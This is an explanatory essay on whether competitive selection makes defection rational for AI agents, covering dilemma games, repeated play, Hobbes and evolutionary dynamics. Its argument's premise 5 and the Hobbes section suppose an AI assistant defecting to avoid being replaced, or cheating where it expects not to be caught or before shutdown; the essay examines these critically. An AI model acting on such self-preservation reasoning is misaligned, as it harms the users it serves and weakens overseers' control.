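# Does competitive selection make defection rational for AI agents that know cooperation pays?

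## The dilemma and the argument that selection makes defection rational

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all of them are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. An agent cooperates when it gives something up to benefit the others, and defects when it declines to. Game theorists have studied such situations since 1950, mostly with people and animals in mind. AI agents, meaning programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision, complicate the problem because many of them can explain fluently why everyone does better under cooperation, while the people who deploy them keep or drop them according to results.

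Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe a case of this kind. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service that limits how much traffic it will take. An assistant can send as many requests as its user's task could use, or it can hold back so that the service stays responsive. If too many assistants don't hold back, the service throttles everyone and they all wait longer, which no user wants. The assistants are anonymous to one another, have no channel for agreeing on fair shares, and decide too quickly for any user to approve each request. Suppose also that users tell one another which model they run, what general instruction they gave it and how satisfied they are, and that the less satisfied of two users tends to switch to the other's set-up.

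### The prisoner's dilemma

The two-player social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners. Each player chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first agent's payoff and the second is the other agent's.

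| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other agent defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection does better in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way, and can ignore what the other will do.

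An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here because an agent that switches to cooperation alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to defection alone raises its payoff from 3 to 5. Both agents prefer 3 to 1, and both may know that they do, but neither can choose between those two outcomes because each controls only its own move. Knowing that cooperation pays therefore does not, by itself, refute the dominance argument.

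All of this concerns a single round. When the same agents expect to meet again, an agent that defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. In this repeated setting, each agent chooses a strategy, which is a complete rule that fixes its action after every possible history of play. Two examples are "always defect" and "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good".

Agents with any goals, selfish or not, can face the dilemma if their payoffs, measured by those goals, fall in the same order. For example, an assistant that has no concern for itself and aims only to finish its user's job by noon can face the payoffs in this table.

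### Many agents at once

For larger groups, the usual model is the public goods game. Each player has one unit and either puts it into a common pot or keeps it. The pot is multiplied by a factor greater than one and split equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. Willis and colleagues set the factor at two. In a group of four, each contributed unit becomes two and returns half a unit to the contributor, who therefore loses half a unit by contributing. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back only a thirty-second of a unit. Each player ends with two units if everyone contributes and one if nobody does. A single free-rider among 63 contributors ends with almost three, while the contributors end with slightly less than two.

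Holding back on a shared service resembles paying into the pot, except that the service may slow down only beyond a certain load. With such a threshold, defection no longer dominates. If just enough other assistants are holding back to keep the service fast, one more aggressive assistant triggers throttling and is delayed along with the rest, so it may do better to hold back too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same structure for supporters deciding whether to vote in an election. It says that in a large group defection still "almost dominates", because a player is unlikely to be at the tipping point and would have no way of knowing it.

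### Reasoning, learning and selection

If the service ran smoothly in spring but by autumn most assistants on it take all they can get, the change could have happened in more than one way.

The assistants may have reasoned their way to defection. An agent that reasons uses its beliefs to work out which option best serves its aims, then acts on the answer. Its decision rests on an argument, which can be good or bad. The word "rational" describes this process.

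Or the assistants may have learned to make aggressive requests. These led to faster results, which earned higher scores in training, and training then made such requests more likely. The same assistants now behave differently, but this could have happened without any of them concluding that defecting was wise.

The remaining possibility is that no assistant changed, and users replaced the set-ups that held back with copies of the ones that pushed. This is selection, the process by which variants with higher fitness become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. A variant's fitness is the rate at which users, developers or anyone else copy or keep it, compared with its rivals. A variant can be a strategy, a prompt or a whole model.

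The simulation by Willis and colleagues defines these terms exactly. A variant is one of three language models paired with an instruction to act either selfishly or for the collective good. Fitness is the total reward an assistant collects over several games, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In each generation, every user is compared with one other user, picked at random, and copies that user's variant with a probability that depends on the difference between their rewards. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when the other user is as far ahead as the games allow, and about 0.27 when the other user is as far behind. Users therefore quite often copy someone who is doing worse, but this is still selection because variants that earn more are more likely to be copied in every generation. The model and the instruction also each change at random at a rate of 0.25% per generation,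 which keeps reintroducing variants that have died out.

In that simulation, the same events can be described as users learning or as assistants undergoing selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) reports a result by Karl Schlag showing that learning and selection can also follow the same equation. If players compare themselves with a random other player and copy a better earner with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings, the population changes by the equation that describes differences in reproduction. A graph of rising defection therefore doesn't show whether the agents changed their minds, were retrained or were replaced.

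*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes competition from selection because competitive pressure can exist where nothing adapts. For example, if users never switch assistants, their assistants can compete hard for capacity without any selection among them.

### The argument

If an agent wants only its own points and plays a single round, defection is already rational by the dominance argument. Selection adds nothing to that case, but it matters for agents that want something else.

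For an assistant that values the other agent's points exactly as much as its own, cooperation is the dominant choice. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 6 to it (3 + 3) and defecting is worth 5 (5 + 0). Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5 (0 + 5) and defecting is worth 2 (1 + 1). But the users who decide whether to copy the assistant look only at the points it earns for its own user, and it still gets 0 whenever it meets a defector, which gets 5. What the agent values therefore differs from what gets it copied, and the argument from selection, which follows, tries to connect the two again.

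1. Agents know that mutual cooperation leaves each of them better off than mutual defection.
2. A defector earns more than the cooperator it meets.
3. Users, developers or markets copy variants that earn more at a higher rate.
4. So defectors spread, whatever the agents understand.
5. An agent whose aims require it to persist does best to defect.

Conclusion: defection is rational for such an agent, even though it knows that cooperation pays.

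Recent work on AI uses the middle steps of this argument. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) asks which forms of AI can survive competition. It discusses the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's 2023 claim that AI systems without moral constraints may have a competitive advantage, because they can behave responsibly when that is useful and still keep other profitable actions open. Premise 5 turns this claim about which systems will survive into a claim about what an agent should do.

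Premise 1 rules out the explanation that the agents defect because they fail to see what cooperation is worth. It isn't used to derive the spread of defectors. There is some evidence that current models do see what cooperation is worth. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models from seven providers played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma under the same prompt, and their written reasons included both the dominance argument and the mutual benefit of cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, even after the other player had betrayed it. GPT-5 Nano appealed to the dominant strategy and cooperated 1.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through round 9 and defected in round 10. Much the same considerations were available to all of them, so a critic can doubt whether a model that writes that cooperation pays knows it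 in any sense that affects what it does.

Premise 2 is true by construction in a single round, where the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A critic can object that real interactions may have other payoffs, either because the agents will meet again or because, as with the throttled service, too many defections hurt the defectors as well.

The case of the assistants gives premise 3 a mechanism, since users see results and copy them. A critic can reply that people also choose software out of habit, brand loyalty or the effort or expense of switching, and that these motives may weaken or break the link between earning and being copied. Willis and colleagues leave all of these motives out of their model.

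Premise 4 needs a short calculation. A defector earns more than a cooperator it meets, but defectors also meet each other and then get only 1 each, so they might not earn more overall. Let *x* be the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random and play one round. A cooperator earns 3*x* on average. A defector earns 5*x* from cooperators and 1 − *x* from other defectors, for a total of 1 + 4*x*. The defector's lead is therefore 1 + *x*, which is positive for every mix. With 90% cooperators, cooperators average 2.7 and defectors 4.6; with 10%, they average 0.3 and 1.4. If the population includes even one defector, the defectors' share therefore grows, and the population's average payoff falls from 3 towards 1. The calculation does not depend on what the agents believe, which is what "whatever the agents understand" means.

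*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the argument with real models. One of its tournaments set a 75% chance of termination, so play was close to a single round. An agent running Google's Gemini switched overwhelmingly to defection and thrived, while an agent running an OpenAI model kept trying to cooperate until selection eliminated it. A critic of premise 4 will challenge the assumption that agents meet at random, since cooperators who mostly meet one another earn 3 each, while defectors who meet only each other earn 1.

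Premise 5 draws on an older idea, that self-preservation is instrumentally valuable for virtually any goal, even to an agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake. *The Selfish Machine*, a critique of the selection argument by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, traces this view to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, among others. By this reasoning, the generous assistant, for which cooperation was dominant, can't help anyone once its user has replaced it, so it should defect to stay in service and do what good it can. A critic can ask whether defecting would preserve this agent and its aims or only make room for more agents that defect.

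A different kind of objection to the step to the conclusion is that a description of what spreads cannot by itself show what anyone ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this charge against evolutionary explanations of social norms and finds it less serious than it looks, because evolutionary game theory already contains a normative part, a theory of rational choice in which agents of limited rationality pursue their own interest as best they can. On that reply, the "ought" comes from the theory of choice and not from the population dynamics. In the argument above, only premise 5 introduces such a theory.

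## When the long-run value of cooperation gives an agent reason to cooperate

The argument from selection starts from the premise that agents know mutual cooperation leaves each of them better off than mutual defection. People often put this more loosely and say that cooperation is instrumentally valuable, meaning that it is worth doing for what it brings about. That phrase can mean at least three things:

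- Every agent gains if all of them cooperate.
- An agent gains when others cooperate with it.
- An agent gains by cooperating itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate (3 points each) than if both defect (1 point each). An agent also gains from the other's cooperation whatever it does itself, since a cooperator then gets 3 points instead of 0, and a defector gains even more, getting 5 instead of 1. But the agent chooses only its own move, and in a single round cooperating always earns it fewer points than defecting. So an agent that wants points can believe that everyone would gain from universal cooperation, and can very much want others to cooperate with it, and still have no reason to cooperate itself.

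The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an eighteenth-century example from David Hume. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both can see that helping each other would be "profitable for us both". But the neighbour would have to help today and rely on the first farmer's help tomorrow, when the first farmer will already have his own corn in and nothing to gain from another day's work. Neither helps, and both lose their harvests, though neither is mistaken about the value of cooperation.

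In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same combination in language models. They gave six recent models four social dilemmas, and all six defected throughout the single-round versions. When they changed the rules so that cooperating could benefit a selfish player, for example by repeating the game, the models cooperated more, and most of the reasons the models gave were at least partly about their own payoff.

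Premise 1 is that everyone gains if everyone cooperates. This is true in any social dilemma, and defection could still be rational. To use the value of cooperation against the argument, a critic needs the stronger claim that the agent gains from its own cooperation. Where that claim is true, defecting is a mistake for an agent that wants points from the game, unless something outside the game outweighs those points.

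### How much future it takes

Suppose the same two agents play repeatedly, and after each round there is a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability, that they play another. They play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten when δ = 0.9. Suppose also that one agent plays Grim, which means it cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever.

An agent that always cooperates with Grim expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

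3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what a defector gains immediately, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls when the punishment starts. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change this threshold, because the chance of another round is always the same, so the agent faces the same comparison each time.

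| Expected total against Grim | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate throughout** | 30 | 4.29 |
| **Defect throughout** | 14 | 5.43 |

When δ is 0.9, the agent loses 16 points by defecting, and when δ is 0.3, it gains a little over one. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive the threshold this way for any payoffs. They note that Grim is the strongest possible punishment, so no other strategy can sustain cooperation in every round at a lower δ. Milder strategies need a higher δ. Against tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, an agent can alternate between defecting and cooperating and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if δ is at least two-thirds.

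Some cooperation is still possible when δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.3, two agents can take turns, so that in each round one cooperates and the other defects. The agent whose turn it is to cooperate expects about 1.65 points from keeping to the arrangement and 1.43 from ending it. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that experiments with human players have found only some signs of such turn-taking.

δ can also stand for how much less a later point is worth to the agent than a point now. The two effects multiply. If an assistant is 90% likely to meet the other again but its user's instructions make a point next round worth half a point today, the effective δ is 0.45, and it does better to defect.

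Premise 2 of the argument, that a defector earns more than the cooperator it meets, still holds when the game is repeated. At δ = 0.9, an agent that always defects against Grim expects 14 points, and its partner expects 9. But the agent could have expected 30 by always cooperating. An agent that wants points should compare its 14 with that 30 rather than with its partner's 9.

### Why cooperation may still not happen

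The calculations above took the other agent's strategy as given. When both agents choose their strategies, many outcomes are possible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a version of the folk theorem in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. The theorem applies to any pattern of play that gives each agent a higher average payoff than the others can hold it down to. If the agents care enough about the future, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields those same averages. With more than two players, the proof needs an extra technical condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself at least 1 per round by defecting, so the theorem covers every reachable pair of averages in which both agents get more than 1.

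The proof for the prisoner's dilemma is simple and goes back to James Friedman. The agents follow the chosen pattern until one of them departs from it, and then both defect forever. This threat is credible because permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium, so neither agent would gain by cooperating while the other defects.

This threat can also sustain unequal cooperation. Suppose one agent cooperates in every round and the other only in every second round, so that the first averages about 1.5 points and the second about 4. At δ = 0.9, the exploited agent still does best to keep cooperating. Starting from a round in which both cooperate, it expects 15.8 points if it continues and 14 if it defects. Knowing that cooperation is beneficial therefore doesn't determine how the agents will divide the gains.

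It also doesn't settle whether they will cooperate at all. If the other agent always defects, each round of cooperation loses the agent a point and changes nothing later. Universal defection is therefore an equilibrium at every δ, even 0.99. What an agent has reason to do depends on what it expects of the other. The following table shows how much by giving the agent's expected total at δ = 0.9 for the two simplest strategies.

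| | Other plays Grim | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Grim** | 30 | 9 |
| **Agent always defects** | 14 | 10 |

Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a game with this structure a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If *p* is the agent's probability that the other plays Grim, Grim is worth 9 + 21*p* and constant defection 10 + 4*p*. Grim is better when *p* exceeds 1/17, or about 6%, so even a small chance that the other will reciprocate is enough when the future counts for this much. At δ = 0.6, the agent must think reciprocation at least as likely as not, and at δ = 0.5 it must be certain of it.

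People's behaviour roughly follows this pattern. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 experimental studies. By the seventh repeated game, 14% of people cooperated in the opening round where mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did where it could, so about half still started by defecting. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was a good bet even for someone quite unsure that the other player would cooperate.

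Experience also made people respond more strongly to δ. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that increasing δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 raises cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in people's first repeated game, but from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. Beginners seem to cooperate at moderate rates whether or not it benefits them, and to learn when it does by playing.

### A known last round

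Everything so far assumes that the agents never know when they are in the last round. Suppose instead that both know there will be exactly ten rounds. Round 10 is then a single prisoner's dilemma, and both defect. Since nothing they do in round 9 can change what happens in round 10, they defect in round 9 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro defected only in the last of its ten rounds, as if it applied only the first step of this reasoning.

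The argument seems to require only that both agents know an upper limit on the number of rounds, not the exact number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a shopkeeper who can't make more than one sale a second and won't live a thousand years. He and his customer can work out that they will never do business more than a trillion times, so the induction could apparently start there. The encyclopedia replies that a fixed δ rules out any such limit, because another round always remains possible. If δ instead falls over time, the induction requires each of them to be able to work out the exact day on which the future stops being worth the wait, and to believe that the other has done the same calculation and expects them to do it too.

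The induction is weakest in its assumption that both agents are rational, know that the other is rational, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) relaxed this assumption slightly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their model, one player, Column, thinks there is a small chance that the other, Row, can only play tit for tat, although Row is in fact an ordinary calculating player.

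If Row defects just after Column has cooperated, it reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player, and both then defect until the end. While many rounds remain, Row loses more from this than it gains from exploiting Column once, so it behaves exactly as a tit-for-tat player would. Column does best to cooperate too, because Row will return its cooperation for most of the game.

The number of final rounds in which cooperation may break down depends on the size of Column's doubt, not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here and a doubt of 10%, the proof guarantees that Row imitates tit for tat while more than 62 rounds remain. If we exclude equilibria that are worse for the players than some other equilibrium, neither player defects while more than 63 rounds remain. In a game of a thousand rounds, they therefore cooperate for at least the first 937. Kreps and colleagues note that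 their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer.

Cooperation is possible even if Column knows that Row isn't restricted to tit for tat, provided Row is unsure whether Column knows. Row then keeps pretending to be restricted to it, and Column goes along because both profit. Rational agents can thus cooperate through a long finite game even when each believes the other is rational.

The kind of doubt matters, however. Kreps and colleagues also found that cooperation is possible if each player suspects that the other might simply enjoy mutual cooperation, but not if only one does. Even when both do, there are equilibria without cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing which irrational behaviour the players suspect, however faintly. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible, and according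 to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough.

Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly in the laboratory and judged it a good predictor of how people played. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it a little unfortunate that such results trace cooperation to something the players don't know. Agents that understood one another perfectly would not have this reason to cooperate.

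### Errors, hidden moves and strangers

Grim works in models where nobody makes mistakes. If each agent defects by accident 1% of the time when it means to cooperate, two Grim players will average about 50 rounds before a slip ends cooperation permanently. Tit for tat recovers, but poorly. After one slip, the two agents take turns punishing each other until another slip interrupts the pattern. In a long game they average 2.25 points per round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this holds however small the error rate is.

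The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. An agent that defects once gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3). If the other agent retaliates in the next round, the defector, now cooperating again, loses 3 points (0 instead of 3). When another round is almost certain, retaliating at least two times in three is enough to cancel the gain on average, so the other agent can forgive up to one defection in three. A formula by Per Molander, which the encyclopedia reproduces, gives the same answer for these payoffs, although the entry's text puts the figure at 25%.

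Defections can also go unseen. Let *d* be the chance that the other agent notices a defection, and suppose that it plays Grim and never mistakes cooperation for defection. Cooperating is then best only if *d* is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which means the other agent must notice at least one defection in nine at δ = 0.9 and every defection at δ = 0.5. A higher δ can make up for poor monitoring, but if defections are never noticed, no δ below 1 makes cooperating best.

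Monitoring is usually poor in large groups. Wolitzky's *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) surveys games in which players see only a shared signal, such as a market price or the pollution level in a common water source, and each player's conduct affects that signal with some random noise. One player's effect on the signal shrinks as the group grows. For any fixed δ, if the signal doesn't become more detailed as the group grows, the players act almost as if there were no future. Assistants that share a rate-limited service are in this position if they can see only how fast it responds. Threatening to punish everyone together hardly helps, because δ would have to approach 1 almost exponentially fast as the group grew.

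When partners are anonymous, an agent can see clearly that its partner defected, but may never meet that partner again or may not recognise it. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can still sustain cooperation when each agent knows only its own experience. In strategies of the kind he studied, an agent that meets a defector defects against everyone from then on. Its partners do the same, and defection spreads until it reaches the agent that started it, so a patient agent won't defect first. Because the number of defectors at first grows exponentially, this threat can deter defection even in a fairly large community.

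Wolitzky argues that this result is too optimistic. Suppose each agent has a small independent chance of being a committed defector, which defects whatever happens. However small that chance, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population fall close to those of mutual defection, no matter how patient the agents are. This happens because a population in which an ordinary agent starts to defect looks the same as one with an extra committed defector, so nobody can punish the agent. A slight doubt about the other's type sustains cooperation between Row and Column, who know each other and suspect a reciprocator, but undermines it among many strangers who suspect a few committed defectors.

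Recognising partners helps if each pair meets often, because every pair can then play its own two-player game. If each pair meets only rarely, cooperation collapses in the same way, unless agents can use gossip or a reputation system to share what they have seen. When Tewolde and colleagues tested language models, repeated play produced cooperation, but that cooperation deteriorated drastically when co-players varied.

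### Hobbes's Foole

An agent may accept all of this and still ask why it should cooperate when defecting would benefit it more. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gives this question to a character he calls the Foole (*Of Other Laws of Nature*, Standard Ebooks). The Foole admits that people make covenants, that they sometimes break them, and that breaking them is called injustice. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be consistent with the reason that leads everyone to pursue his own good. He is thinking especially of a breach so profitable that a man can disregard other people's blame and power, as when he seizes a kingdom.

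Hobbes limits the question to cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power can compel performance. He doesn't ask anyone to perform first with no assurance that the other will follow, since he thinks such promises don't bind. The farmer whose neighbour has already brought in his corn for him is an example of the first kind of case, and Hobbes thinks this farmer has reason to return the help.

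Hobbes's main argument is that breaking a covenant risks exclusion from society. Nobody can hope to survive alone, so everyone depends on confederates. A man who breaks his covenant, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, can join or remain in a society only "by the error of them that receive him", and he can't reasonably count on such errors. If the breach turns out well, that is luck and doesn't make the decision wise. Hobbes argues similarly against seizing a kingdom. The rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him.

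In terms of the repeated game, exclusion is the punishment that makes cooperation worthwhile for an agent, and Hobbes supposes it to be much harsher than Grim's punishment. A harsher punishment can deter defection even when detection is less likely. If an excluded agent gets nothing in each later round, instead of the 1 point from mutual defection, the chance of detection needed to deter defection at δ = 0.9 falls from about 11% to about 7%. Making the punishment harsher still lowers that chance further, but never to zero.

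So Hobbes's answer depends on a factual claim, that no one can safely count on the errors of others. This answer is strong for someone who must live among the same people for decades and can't tell who may be watching. It is much weaker for an agent with good evidence that a particular defection will never be discovered. It also gives an agent little reason to cooperate in its last round, because there are no later rounds from which to exclude it. An assistant that knows its user will switch it off tonight is in that position in its final exchange. If it cares only about future points, it has no instrumental reason to cooperate, unless, as the philosopher David Gauthier proposed, it can be rational to keep to a disposition that one had good reason to adopt earlier.

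## What selection rewards, and whether cooperation lasts under it

Hobbes addressed his answer to an agent that weighs what it might lose by breaking an agreement, but selection doesn't require such an agent. According to premise 4, defectors spread regardless of what the agents understand, because defectors earn more than the cooperators they meet (premise 2) and users, developers or markets copy higher earners at a higher rate (premise 3).

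### The replicator equation

Take a population so large that luck averages out, whose members meet at random. Let *x* be the share of agents that use a given strategy, *f* that strategy's average payoff, and *f̄* the average payoff of the whole population. The replicator equation gives the speed at which the share changes:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*).

A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. A strategy that nobody uses stays at zero, because selection only copies strategies already in use. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also divides by *f̄*, which changes the speed but not the direction.

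In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, defectors score 1 + *x* points more than cooperators, where *x* is the share of cooperators. The equation then becomes d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*), so the share of cooperators falls in any mixed population. Suppose each generation copies agents in proportion to their payoffs. A population that starts with 90% cooperators has 84% in the next generation, then 75%, 63%, 48%, 31%, 16% and 5%, and less than 1% by the eighth. The average payoff drops from 2.9 points to just over 1.

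The equation has no term for what the agents understand. Understanding matters only if it changes what an agent does, and therefore what it earns. Two populations that play the same strategies follow the same path, even if every agent in one can explain why cooperation pays and no agent in the other can. To that extent premise 4 is right. But the equation has no term for defection either. Any strategy that earns more than the average spreads, and which strategies earn more depends on the game.

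Biologists also use a test that skips the dynamics. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973, and it asks whether a population that already uses a strategy can resist a few newcomers that use another. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, one of two conditions holds:

- S earns more against S than M does.
- S and M earn the same against S, but S earns more against M than M does.

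The second condition applies to newcomers that do as well as the established strategy while they are rare, and requires that they do worse than it once they start meeting one another. In a single round, defection passes the test because, against a defector, another defector gets 1 and a cooperator gets 0. Cooperation fails because, against a cooperator, a defector gets 5 and another cooperator gets 3.

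### Winning every pairing and still losing ground

When each pair plays repeatedly with a continuation probability of 0.9, tit for tat earns the same totals as Grim against itself and against constant defection, because it makes the same moves. Two reciprocators get 30 points each, and two defectors get 10 each. When a reciprocator meets a defector, the reciprocator gets 9 and the defector gets 14.

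A defector outscores any reciprocator it meets, so premise 2 still holds. But if *x* is the share of agents that play tit for tat, those agents average 9 + 21*x* points and the defectors average 10 + 4*x*. In an evenly split population, tit for tat averages 19.5 points and defection averages 12. Tit for tat spreads whenever *x* exceeds 1/17, or about 6%.

So premise 4 doesn't follow from premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 compares two agents in one encounter, but users who copy the best performers compare what agents earn from everyone they meet. A reciprocator loses to each defector by a few points but makes up for it by earning 30 points from each fellow reciprocator, more than any defector can earn from one. In the single-round game, the agent that wins each encounter does also earn more overall, because a defector earns 5 points from a cooperator, while another cooperator earns only 3.

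The figure of 1/17 appeared earlier as the probability of reciprocation above which an agent should cooperate. Here it is the share of the population that tit for tat must exceed to spread, regardless of what the agents believe. For an average of *n* rounds, this threshold is 1/(2*n* − 3), which is 1/197 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.5 the threshold is 1, so tit for tat never spreads. When its share is *x*, it averages 1 + 5*x* and the defectors average 2 + 4*x*, so the defectors stay ahead until no tit-for-tat players are left.

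Below the barrier, premise 4 is true even at δ = 0.9. A lone reciprocator among defectors earns 9 points while they earn 10 from one another, so selection removes it. Always defecting and tit for tat are each stable against a few agents that play the other, and in a very large population the starting mix determines which takes over. Something else has to lift reciprocators over the barrier, such as a tendency for relatives, neighbours or members of the same group to meet more often than by chance.

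### Luck in small populations

In a finite population, a strategy can spread by luck. In the standard model, the Moran process, each step copies one agent, picked with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. The population size, *N*, stays fixed, and without mutation one strategy eventually takes over completely. A single newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage takes over with probability 1/*N*, because every agent is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole later population. Selection favours a newcomer's takeover if its probability is higher than 1/*N*.

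*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) applies this test to a single tit-for-tat agent among constant defectors. With the payoffs used here, ten rounds, and fitness equal to payoff, the paper's formula gives a lone tit-for-tat agent among nine defectors about a 17% chance of taking over, compared with 10% by luck alone. It starts behind, scoring 9 points against the defectors' average of 10.4. But if chance produces a single copy of it, the two tit-for-tat agents average 11.3 points and the defectors 10.9, so selection then favors tit for tat. A lone defector among nine tit-for-tat agents has only a 0.7% chance of taking over. If rare mutations keep introducing both strategies, and there are no others, the population spends about 96% of its time playing tit for tat.

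Nowak and colleagues found that cooperation gets started most easily in populations of intermediate size. Among three agents, the reciprocator's chance is about 30%, slightly worse than luck, because with so few agents, helping a rival substantially lowers an agent's relative standing. In a population of a thousand, the chance falls below one in a thousand, because the reciprocators would need dozens of lucky steps in a row.

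They also found that in large populations where the game only slightly affects fitness, selection favours the takeover if the barrier is below one-third. This means tit for tat must out-earn constant defection when a third of the agents already play it. With the payoffs used here, that requires more than three rounds on average, so δ must be above two-thirds. Small populations need longer games, averaging more than 6.75 rounds for four agents and more than 10.5 for three.

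Constant defection is still evolutionarily stable by Maynard Smith's test in all these cases. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the test is too weak for finite populations, so they also require selection to oppose a complete takeover by the newcomer. Defection often fails this stricter test. But selection can favour a takeover without making it likely, since 83% of lone reciprocators in the population of ten still die out.

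### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other for 200 rounds, and the highest total score won. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63 (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007, *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*). Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, the simplest entry, won both, even though the entrants to the second tournament knew the result of the first and had tried to design something better.

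Tit for tat won without ever outscoring a partner. It defects only in reply to a defection, so in any match it gets the 5 points for exploiting a cooperator no more often than its partner does. Programs that beat their partners earned little from one another. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists four traits that Axelrod identified in the successful entries: never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving a partner that returns to cooperating, and being easy to understand.

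A strategy's tournament score depends on the other strategies entered, which limits what these results can show. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments of different types and found that none performed well in all of them. A tournament also involves no selection, because nobody copies the winning strategies.

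Axelrod added selection in 1987. He let strategies that remembered the last three rounds compete, reproduce and mutate in populations of 20 for 50 to 150 generations. There are 2⁷⁰ such strategies, or about 10²¹. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) reports that strategies resembling tit for tat became common in Axelrod's simulations, and that even in these short runs cooperation sometimes collapsed into defection before reciprocators took over again.

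### Why cooperation collapses and comes back

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no strategy without a random element is evolutionarily stable by Maynard Smith's definition when the game is repeated. They wrote that this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions.

Selection acts only on what agents do, and in any population some situations never come up. When everyone plays tit for tat, nobody defects, so selection can't act on how an agent would respond to a defection. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 30 points, the same as everyone else. Tit for tat fails the test because this agent ties with it on both conditions.

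A strategy that ties with tit for tat can pull ahead when a third strategy is present. Suppose a few agents in a tit-for-tat population play a suspicious version, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Ordinary tit for tat gets locked into alternating retaliation with such an agent and earns 23.7 points at δ = 0.9. A more tolerant strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, ignores the opening defection and earns 27. It spreads because it does just as well as tit for tat with everyone else.

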